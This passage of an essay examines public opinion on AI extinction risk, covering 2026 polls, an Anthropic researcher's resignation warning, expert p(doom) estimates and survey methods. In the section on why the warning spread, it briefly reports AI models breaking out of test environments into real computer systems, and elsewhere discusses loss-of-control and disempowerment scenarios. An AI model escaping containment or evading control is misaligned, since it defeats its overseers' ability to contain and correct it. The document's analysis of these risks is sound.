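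These explanations can all be partly true, and the evidence for each is indirect. Researchers could test them better by interviewing the same people repeatedly and asking those who became more worried what changed their minds.

### Surviving with nothing left to do

Questions about extinction don't measure fear of a future in which superintelligence arrives, nobody dies and machines provide everything anyone could want. People in that future might still have no useful work, no achievements that matter and no influence over what happens next. A permanent loss of influence would still count as an existential catastrophe.

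Some people who follow AI closely have described feeling this fear themselves. One middle-aged writer had spent much of their youth learning software that is now obsolete, and felt adrift as valuable, once-scarce things such as interesting information became abundant. Another wrote that their enjoyment of life depended on being useful, having political influence and competing with other people on roughly equal terms. To them, a future in which machines gradually took over every human skill seemed in many ways worse than a sudden death.

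The usual reply is that people still enjoy chess, even though computers have beaten the best human players for decades, because much of the pleasure comes from improving and from playing against friends. This is a good answer for hobbies, but it works less well for someone trying to cure a disease, who would have little reason to continue if a machine had already found the cure. It also does not address power, since chess players who lose to a computer keep their jobs and their votes.

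Optimists also point out that people probably dreaded the industrial revolution, yet few of their descendants would choose to go back. The parallel is imperfect because those machines mostly replaced muscles, and factories still needed human minds. The fate of people who fail to adapt also matters. A peasant who lost his land to a factory owner could starve, while someone who ignores a new social network only misses some fun. People could try to agree on a slow transition that ends pain and early death but keeps the rest of life much as it is. But each person would be tempted to ask a machine for a secret advantage, such as 20 extra IQ points, and once enough people had done so, the others would have to follow.

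Pollsters have measured parts of this fear. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 50% of respondents were very concerned that AI would diminish human creativity and drive, and 57% that people would have less oversight of decisions. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Worry about creativity and drive had risen from 44% to 49% between March and June 2025. These answers may have little to do with the singularity, though, because a parent whose son gets a chatbot to write his essays could be very concerned about human drive without ever having thought about superintelligence.

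People were more pessimistic about jobs across the country than about their own. Seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but only 36% of employed people in the YouGov survey were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI. Neither poll included a question about whether people would miss working if they no longer needed the money, which is the harder problem if there is plenty for everyone.

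The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) found that 65.9% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would allow humanity to push beyond its current limits, and 64.4% agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. At least 30% must have agreed with both, so many people expect the transhumanists' central promise to come true and also see what people might lose.

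The most direct evidence about influence comes from the Bryson Gillette poll that FLI published. In it, 65% of respondents thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same about extinction. Some of them may have imagined machines seizing power by force. The question did not distinguish that from people gladly handing over one decision after another because machines make better decisions.

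## September to December 2026: insiders' warnings and the public response

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Explaining his decision on X, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Within hours, researchers still working at AI companies publicly agreed with him, and an argument mostly confined to specialists became national news. By the weekend a pollster was asking Americans about it. Most saw a real danger, but it is much harder to show that the warnings had changed their minds.

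### Who said what

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

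Coxon was describing what other people believed, and he gave no probability. He said that executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press but admitted their fear in private. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, although his colleagues' replies make his account more believable.

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also called the risk from existing models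 "low" and said he was worried about rapid advances and self-improvement.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He gave no percentage, and neither did Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

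Some news reports blurred these differences. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, reported that two Anthropic employees had put the chance at 10% within ten years. Of the three Anthropic employees who backed Coxon most prominently, only Hubinger gave a figure, "more than 10%".

People outside Anthropic gave similar warnings over the next two days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. "It was literally my day job to think about how to stop that," he added,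 in a post that Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* quotes.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a more conditional warning. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and engineers to make it safe, but he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If companies built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". He published this on the day he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, so he evidently thought working with the company could still help.

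### What one in ten means

Hubinger's estimate was not unusual for his profession. In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that the cause would be people losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10%. The wording affected specialists' answers too, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and can't be likelier than all of them combined.

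Researchers call such an estimate "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but they define doom differently. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Estimates range from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, whose own range is 10–20%, had told CNN in August that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

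According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI company can use a 10% estimate as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented event. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and odds that high justify their alarm.

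If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the overall risk is 10%, and a 10% chance of losing 8.3 billion people is an expected loss of 830 million. Uncertainty is a reason to distrust the exact figure, but not to treat the risk as zero.

### Why this warning spread

Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and the main one had passed 150 million by 10 September. Earlier warnings drew far fewer. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the episode with Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and with Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for about four months.

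One difference is that current employees backed Coxon. When the person in charge of solving the problem says he hasn't solved it, he is harder to dismiss than a disgruntled former employee.

Events over the summer had also made the warning easier to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

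Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres, which were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Polls began to show majority opposition to them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies over their power bills may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. But Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning, and his warning travelled a hundredth as far as Coxon's, so the backlash can't be the whole explanation.

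Luck may account for some of the rest. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and it can start with something as trivial as the hour of a post.

Lichtenberg also treats the post's 100 million views as a sign of what the public will now accept, which goes too far. One person can view a post several times, X has users all over the world, and many who saw the post presumably scrolled past it or thought it was nonsense.

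### Sincere, mistaken or selling something

Some critics suspected that the posts were advertising, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. They reasoned that if AI was powerful enough to kill everyone, it must also be powerful enough to make a lot of money. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, was "shocked" by the posts and suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

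This theory fits Coxon badly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks stayed, so they can't make the same defence. But "we have no plan" is an odd thing to tell investors, and the posts soon caused the company trouble. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded a halt to the share sale until somebody had investigated the claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

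Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the insiders' warnings a "doom loop" and said that free markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could reduce the harm. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time.

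The computer scientist Cal Newport made the most detailed objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He argues that the frightening incidents all involved one narrow kind of AI agent. An agent is a simple program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use agents safely. The dangerous ones had hacking tools, a model without its usual safeguards, few limits on their actions and days to run unsupervised. Newport proposes that companies stop building that kind, which he thinks would cost them almost nothing.

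Newport doubts that these agents could become superintelligent by themselves, because language models are good at some tasks and poor at others. That describes the models of September 2026, and Hubinger had already said that the risk from those was low. The warning was about successors that AI systems would help design, and the current models' uneven abilities are weak evidence about them. Despite the insults, Newport and Coxon both want the companies to stop racing towards more powerful autonomous systems.

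Newport also revives the old charge of religious thinking. He suspects that the companies' leaders see themselves as prophets of a "digital deity" that will heal the world or destroy it. His readers' comments include most of the attitudes people have taken to the singularity since the 1960s, except welcome. One was angry that nobody had voted for "our species to be erased". Another felt powerless, and a third suspected the companies of wanting regulations that smaller rivals couldn't afford. A fourth had been betting on extinction for a year and advised people to work out how they would face it. Blog commenters are not a representative sample, but these four responses would be hard to capture in a single poll question about concern.

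### Four polls and their headlines

Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the main results, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, and Sputnik reports several others. CBS News published a poll in *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University released one on 30 September. In October, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

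| Poll | What it asked US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
| Public First, 13–15 September | Whether to pause development or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Public First, 13–15 September | Whether to accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety | 43% accept it, 37% would take the risk to stay ahead |
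| CBS News, 18 September | What should happen to AI development | Slow it, but do not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | Which of four options on pace comes closest to their view | 30% stop until experts can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
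| Quinnipiac University, 30 September | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, October | The speed of AI development | Most said too fast |

Journalists reported the first row as a finding about emotion. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) added up the top three answers, and Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But Public First had asked how big the risk was, not how people felt about it. Dana, the imaginary respondent who thinks extinction somewhat likely and isn't very worried, would count as terrified. Agreeing that there is a "moderate" risk that AI "could" destroy humanity is also a cautious position, and Hubinger's 10% might well count as moderate.

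Quinnipiac did ask about concern, and its figure is higher still, at 73%. That includes anyone "somewhat" concerned that future systems could "potentially" threaten survival, and many of these people may not have been thinking of a machine with goals of its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So at least 40% of all respondents were concerned about survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater worry. The fear that a terrorist will use a chatbot to design a virus, for example, is a fear of AI but not of the singularity.

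The polls seem to disagree about whether Americans want to stop AI or only slow it down. Most of the difference probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Public First offered only a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause. With those options, a respondent who wanted companies to be more careful had to choose a pause. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, and only 30% wanted to stop. CBS's finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it agrees with Quinnipiac's.

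Support for independent safety standards that might slow AI down was 86%, but support for safety fell to 43% when it meant letting other countries get ahead. The questions were also framed differently, and independent standards sound more appealing than falling behind. Even so, a politician who saw only the 86% figure would overestimate how much voters were prepared to give up.

Public First found that supporters of different parties agreed more on the danger than on the remedy. Some 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk, and equal shares of both groups called destruction almost certain. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. YouGov had found a wider gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction.

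About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Did the warnings change people's minds?

A poll taken after an event can't by itself show how the event changed opinion. Nearly all the questions in these polls were new, so only one result allows a fair comparison. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, as it had in a poll released on 30 March. In September 53% said more harm and 34% more good, which the university describes as "little changed".

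This is evidence that the public had not generally turned against AI, which is a little surprising after a summer of escaped models and two weeks of headlines about extinction. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone who came to believe in September that AI might kill everyone by 2035 could still expect it to be useful for everyday tasks until then. The polls were also six months apart, so a rise after Coxon's post could have cancelled out an earlier fall.

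Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable with the 45% of Americans who told YouGov six months earlier, in spring, that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, because the questions are too different. YouGov let people say they were not sure, and 18% did. Leaving them out raises YouGov's figure to about 55%. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten human survival", is also easier to be concerned about than YouGov's, "cause the end of the human race". The remaining 18-point difference might be due to the wording, to the warnings or to both.

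YouGov could settle much of this by repeating its spring question with a sample of the whole public and comparing the results. Jones's survey of support for AI, which recruits 11 people a day, could help show when any change happened. But it would have reached only about 230 people in the three weeks after Coxon resigned, too few to detect much less than a collapse in support.

The warnings got attention, but there is no good evidence yet that they changed what the public believes. They may have mattered more by making existing worries harder for politicians to ignore. In June only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a month of front-page coverage could raise that figure without making more people fear extinction.

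### What governments and campaigners did

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI companies as "in full panic" that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced development until safety rules were in place. It had not become law by December. Trump dismissed talk of extinction, but on 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that an intelligence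 explosion could threaten human survival. By early December, none of these steps had stopped a company from developing more powerful AI.

### Can expecting a singularity disrupt society?

A month before Coxon resigned, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), distinguished the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a sudden break in the life of a society that happens because people think the technological one is coming. He thinks the most consequential disruption may come from this reaction and not only from AI itself.

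Jedlička criticizes recent scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which nobody seizes power but people slowly hand over their jobs, culture and government to AI until they no longer control anything. He objects that the people in these scenarios never fight back. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, as when job losses weaken the institutions that might have protected workers, but none that slows the process. He finds this implausible because people notice what is happening to them and react.

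He illustrates how a belief can have such effects with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If enough customers think that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A forecast of superintelligence might similarly attract investors, whose money then helps to build it. But a forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, as when residents warned of a flood pile up sandbags and stay dry. Jedlička expects the path of AI to branch, reverse or jump as people organise for and against it, and a reversal could mean that the singularity never happens. In 2010, Chalmers had also listed active prevention among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion.

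The events of autumn 2026 support part of this. Although no superintelligence existed, the prospect of one led a researcher to give up his shares, senators to propose a ban and non-profits to go to court. Opposition came quickly and from people who agree on little else, which Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out. Amodei published an essay calling on the top US companies to slow down together, and Musk and Altman endorsed it.

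People were also reacting to events that had already happened, not only to what they expected. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work because models had broken into real systems in the summer. Governors who restricted data centres were mostly responding to voters' complaints about current problems. If people react mainly to harm they can already see, they may react to superintelligence too late, because on the catastrophe view the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

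The reaction was also too small to count as a break in the life of a society. Quinnipiac's figures barely changed, the accord was voluntary and the bill had not passed. Three months is a short time, as Jedlička could reply, but his idea can't be tested without a threshold. A reasonable threshold would be a government or company abandoning a more powerful model that it could have built, because people feared what would follow.

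Meanwhile the expectation was pushing the companies to move faster. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Two days earlier, Pachocki had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). By Coxon's account, Anthropic's staff raced because they were sure that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. Vinge made nearly the same prediction about governments in 1993, and a company that believes this prediction has a reason to hurry even if its own researchers are frightened.

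## Who is afraid, and how firm the answers are

A national figure such as Quinnipiac's 73% includes both people who have worried about superintelligence for years and people who first thought about it when a pollster asked. Researchers can find out who is afraid by comparing countries and groups. It is harder to find out how firm the fear is, but they can argue with people and see whether the answers change, or check whether fear affects people's behavior.

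### Afraid of the singularity, fairly happy with AI

Very few psychologists have asked people about the singularity by name. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) questioned 159 Americans through Prolific for *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements expressing fear, such as concern that AI would "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable", and four about general feelings, such as optimism at the thought of the singularity.

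On scales from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, participants averaged 3.38 for fear of the singularity and 2.61 for positive feelings about it, so the typical participant mildly dreaded it. The same people were mildly favourable to AI itself. They rated it between opposites such as bad and good on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and averaged 4.79. The two attitudes are compatible, since a person can find a chatbot useful and still fear later AI systems.

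Participants who feared the singularity more tended to like AI less, with a rank correlation of −0.30. A correlation of −1 would mean that ranking participants by fear exactly reversed their ranking by liking for AI, while 0 would mean no such pattern. Squaring −0.30 gives 0.09, so fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how participants ranked on liking AI. Liking for AI was more strongly correlated with positive feelings about the singularity (0.57) and with expecting good consequences from it, such as more jobs (0.58).

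When Coelho and colleagues put fear and feelings into one statistical model, the fear result changed sign. Among people with equally warm feelings about the singularity, the more fearful ones liked AI slightly more (a total effect of 0.317). Coelho and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps people who take the singularity seriously are both more afraid of AI and more impressed by it. The result could also be an artefact, because the two scales are so strongly correlated (−0.58) that the model may not separate their effects properly.

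With 159 people, the true correlation between fear and attitudes could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.44 to −0.15, so the sample is large enough to show that they are related but too small to show how closely. Coelho and colleagues found no link between political views and any of these attitudes, but this is poor evidence because 82% of their participants placed themselves between the far left and the centre. They suggest that education campaigns could reduce fear by correcting exaggerated claims. That assumes the fear is mistaken, which a survey of feelings can't show.

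### A warning and its audience

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. Before and after the event, audience members answered an anonymous poll on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 in the hall, who completed both polls.

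Their average estimate before Soares spoke was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Most of this gap probably comes from self-selection. Suppose one person in ten puts the risk at 70% and everyone else puts it at 5%, for an average of 11.5%. If the worried people are 20 times as likely to attend a talk with that title, the audience's average will be about 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. There is some direct evidence that this audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

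The question was also different. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes disaster more likely. They offered seven ranges, with 40–60% in the middle, whereas the AI researchers had to give their own number. Someone at Harvard who had no idea could choose the middle range and be counted as 50%.

After the event the average was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Those who knew least about the subject were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 who had previously heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

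Some of the increase may be politeness towards Soares, who had just argued that everyone would die. Another 40 people filled in only the first poll, and if none of them changed their minds, the average rise falls from 6 points to about 4. The organisers waited until afterwards to ask how familiar people had been with the topic, and by then anyone Soares had persuaded might well have felt that they had known very little. Nobody polled the audience again weeks later, so we don't know whether the effect lasted.

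### Why experts are no firmer

The public's answers are hard to check against expert opinion, because experts disagree widely and survey results depend partly on which experts reply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because studying safety makes people worried, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

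Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, think that much of the disagreement isn't technical. For *Making AI Inevitable*, they studied the assumptions in each side's writing and did no survey. They focused on whether AGI would transform society, not on whether it would be good or bad. "Transformationalists" such as Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman think it would, and sceptics doubt it. Fisher and Severini argue that the two sides differ over three questions that science can't currently settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological growth keeps accelerating or levels off.

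Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether the curves of technological progress will keep accelerating. Modis, who had supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thought they would flatten into an S shape. Both kinds of forecast have a poor record. In 2005 Modis predicted that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

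Fisher and Severini also criticise a survey of experts that Bostrom relied on in 2014 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. This is the same problem as in the Harvard case, since people who dismiss the idea of AGI rarely attend conferences about it or answer questionnaires on when it will arrive. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and said he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

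All this is a good reason not to treat an expert's percentage as a measurement. But Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and part of the dispute has since become easier to test. For instance, METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is directly relevant to whether progress is accelerating, though its figures are uncertain.

### What a random sample of Swedes expected

A random sample avoids the worst of the self-selection because people don't have to seek out the subject to take part. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited 4,046 randomly chosen Swedish adults to answer a survey between June and October 2024, at first online and later also on paper. They received 1,026 answers, a response rate of 25%, which still leaves room for bias.

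Respondents judged whether each of six developments would ever happen. Most (83%) expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs. Only 41% expected mass unemployment, 40% a much better standard of living and 39% serious damage to democracy. About a third (34%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but under 10% expected them within ten years.

The researchers then sorted respondents by their patterns of answers. The largest group, 47%, was optimistic and saw little danger. Another 42% were ambivalent. Most of them expected medical breakthroughs, but about two-thirds also expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% thought both good and bad outcomes were unlikely. Fors Connolly and colleagues call this last group "skeptical or indifferent", but their answers are evidence only of skepticism, not of indifference.

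### China and the West

The largest differences are between countries. In March and April 2026 Ipsos polled 23,532 adults online in 32 countries about products and services that use AI. Malay Mail (2026) gives these results:

| Where | More benefits than drawbacks | "Makes me excited" |
|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | 83% |
| Average of 32 countries | 55% | 51% |
| Western Europe | 44% | 38% |
| United States | 38% | 33% |

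A 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries produced a smaller gap in the same direction. According to *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post quoting the New York Times, 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

Pew's results also fit, although Pew used a different method. It interviewed 28,333 adults in 25 countries by phone in early 2025 and surveyed Americans separately, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI and 42% were equally both, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy. eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact* reports that only 16% of adults in South Korea and 19% in India were mainly concerned.

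Wealth may be part of the reason. In a newer Pew survey of 37 countries, concern was especially widespread in high-income ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People in those countries were also more likely to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). But wealth can't explain everything, since South Korea is rich and was among the least worried countries in 2025.

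*Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, explains national attitudes to AI by how each country has used the technology and how its leaders talk about it. Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and the magazine Asterisk suggests that in such a population optimism and fear "can look identical from the outside". A woman who signs up for an AI course because she is terrified of losing her job would look like an enthusiast in most surveys. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

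None of these surveys asked about superintelligence, so they can't show that the Chinese are less afraid of extinction than Americans. The best comparison on extinction is Public First's poll for Politico in September 2026, which covered six Western countries. The share who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity ranged from 55% to 65%, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* that the share was 62.3% in France and clearly lower only in Germany and Spain. This 10-point range is much smaller than the 47-point gap between China and the United States in the Ipsos poll.

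The only survey from China covered students at elite universities. They ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, but 85% wanted the government to regulate AI. They are a narrow group, but their answers suggest that people can want regulation without fearing extinction.

It is less clear whether the world is becoming more worried. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Ipsos (2026) found that over the following year the share fell in 17 of the 28 countries it had polled both times. This is weak evidence of a turn, because if each country had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least 17 falls would still happen about one time in six.

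### Women, older people, believers and users

Women are usually more worried about AI than men. Pew found this in its 2025 survey, Coelho and colleagues found it for fear of the singularity, and female students in the Chinese survey were slightly less optimistic than male students. The exception is Sweden, where men's odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic were about 1.5 times women's. The difference between the sexes recurs often enough to be real, but it is generally small.

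People with less education are also more worried in most surveys, including Pew's in 2025 and Monmouth's in 2015. In Sweden, education predicted attitudes better than sex, age or knowledge of AI did. The odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic were 2.6 times as high for people who had studied beyond secondary school. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that people with less education may doubt that they would share in the benefits. Coelho and colleagues found no link with education, though their sample was small and many participants had degrees.

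Attitudes vary less consistently with age. Older adults were more concerned in Pew's survey. In Coelho's, they felt slightly less positive about the singularity but were not significantly more afraid of it. In Sweden, older people leaned towards the optimistic group, though age made no significant difference overall. Among Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people expected it sooner. Perhaps older people like AI products less but do not fear AI more as a threat to humanity.

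The evidence on religion comes almost entirely from Coelho and colleagues. More religious participants expected worse consequences from the singularity (a correlation of 0.21), but they were not significantly more afraid of it. The study compared five personal characteristics with five attitudes. Four of these 25 comparisons were significant, when about one would probably appear so by chance. The link with religion was the strongest of the four and may well be real, but nearly half the participants were not religious, and earlier research on religion and AI has produced mixed results.

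People who use technology more tend to like AI more, though they can still be worried about it. Heavy internet users were keener on AI in Pew's survey, and participants who used AI more had better opinions of it in Coelho's. But in 2023 Morning Consult found that weekly users of AI were more concerned about AGI than people who had never used AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of public opinion research, similarly reports that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can be more concerned about particular risks.

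### Opinions made up on the spot

People often answer questions they have never considered, and Rethink Priorities worried in 2023 that it was collecting "pseudo-opinions". The Swedish survey contains a possible example. In it, 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected computers or robots that could do every kind of job as well as people. So at least 5% or so expected superintelligent machines without expecting machines that could do all of people's jobs.

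That may be confusion, or it may be a considered view. A superintelligence might be better than any general at strategy and still be worse than a human as a plumber or priest. The question also offered only two answers, "will" and "will not", so anyone who was unsure had to guess. Pew's June 2026 survey let people say they were not sure, and 14% did so when asked how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years (Pew Research Center, 2026). More people are unsure when the subject is extinction.

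Invented answers can't fully explain the results, because the answers are more consistent than invented ones would be. In Coelho's study, agreeing with the fear statements meant being afraid and agreeing with the statements about feelings meant being hopeful, so someone who agreed with everything would score high on both scales. If most participants had done this, the two scores would have risen together, but people who scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Careless clicking is also a smaller problem here than for rare attitudes such as the need for chaos. If 3% of respondents answer at random, a true figure of 45% barely changes.

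YouGov found 46% of Americans concerned about extinction in April 2023 and 45% in spring 2026. A stable national figure like this is weaker evidence of firm opinions than it appears. The concerned Americans could be largely the same people both times, or millions could have changed their minds in each direction. A pollster would have to interview the same people twice to find out.

Kestin and Soares interviewed the same audience members twice, only about an hour apart, and 61% gave the same answer both times. But before the talk only 17% were very or completely confident in their estimate, even though most of them had already heard at least a moderate amount about the subject. The general public has presumably heard less. Most people's fear is probably a real reaction that they haven't thought through, and a good speaker might shift it considerably in either direction.

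### What the wording does

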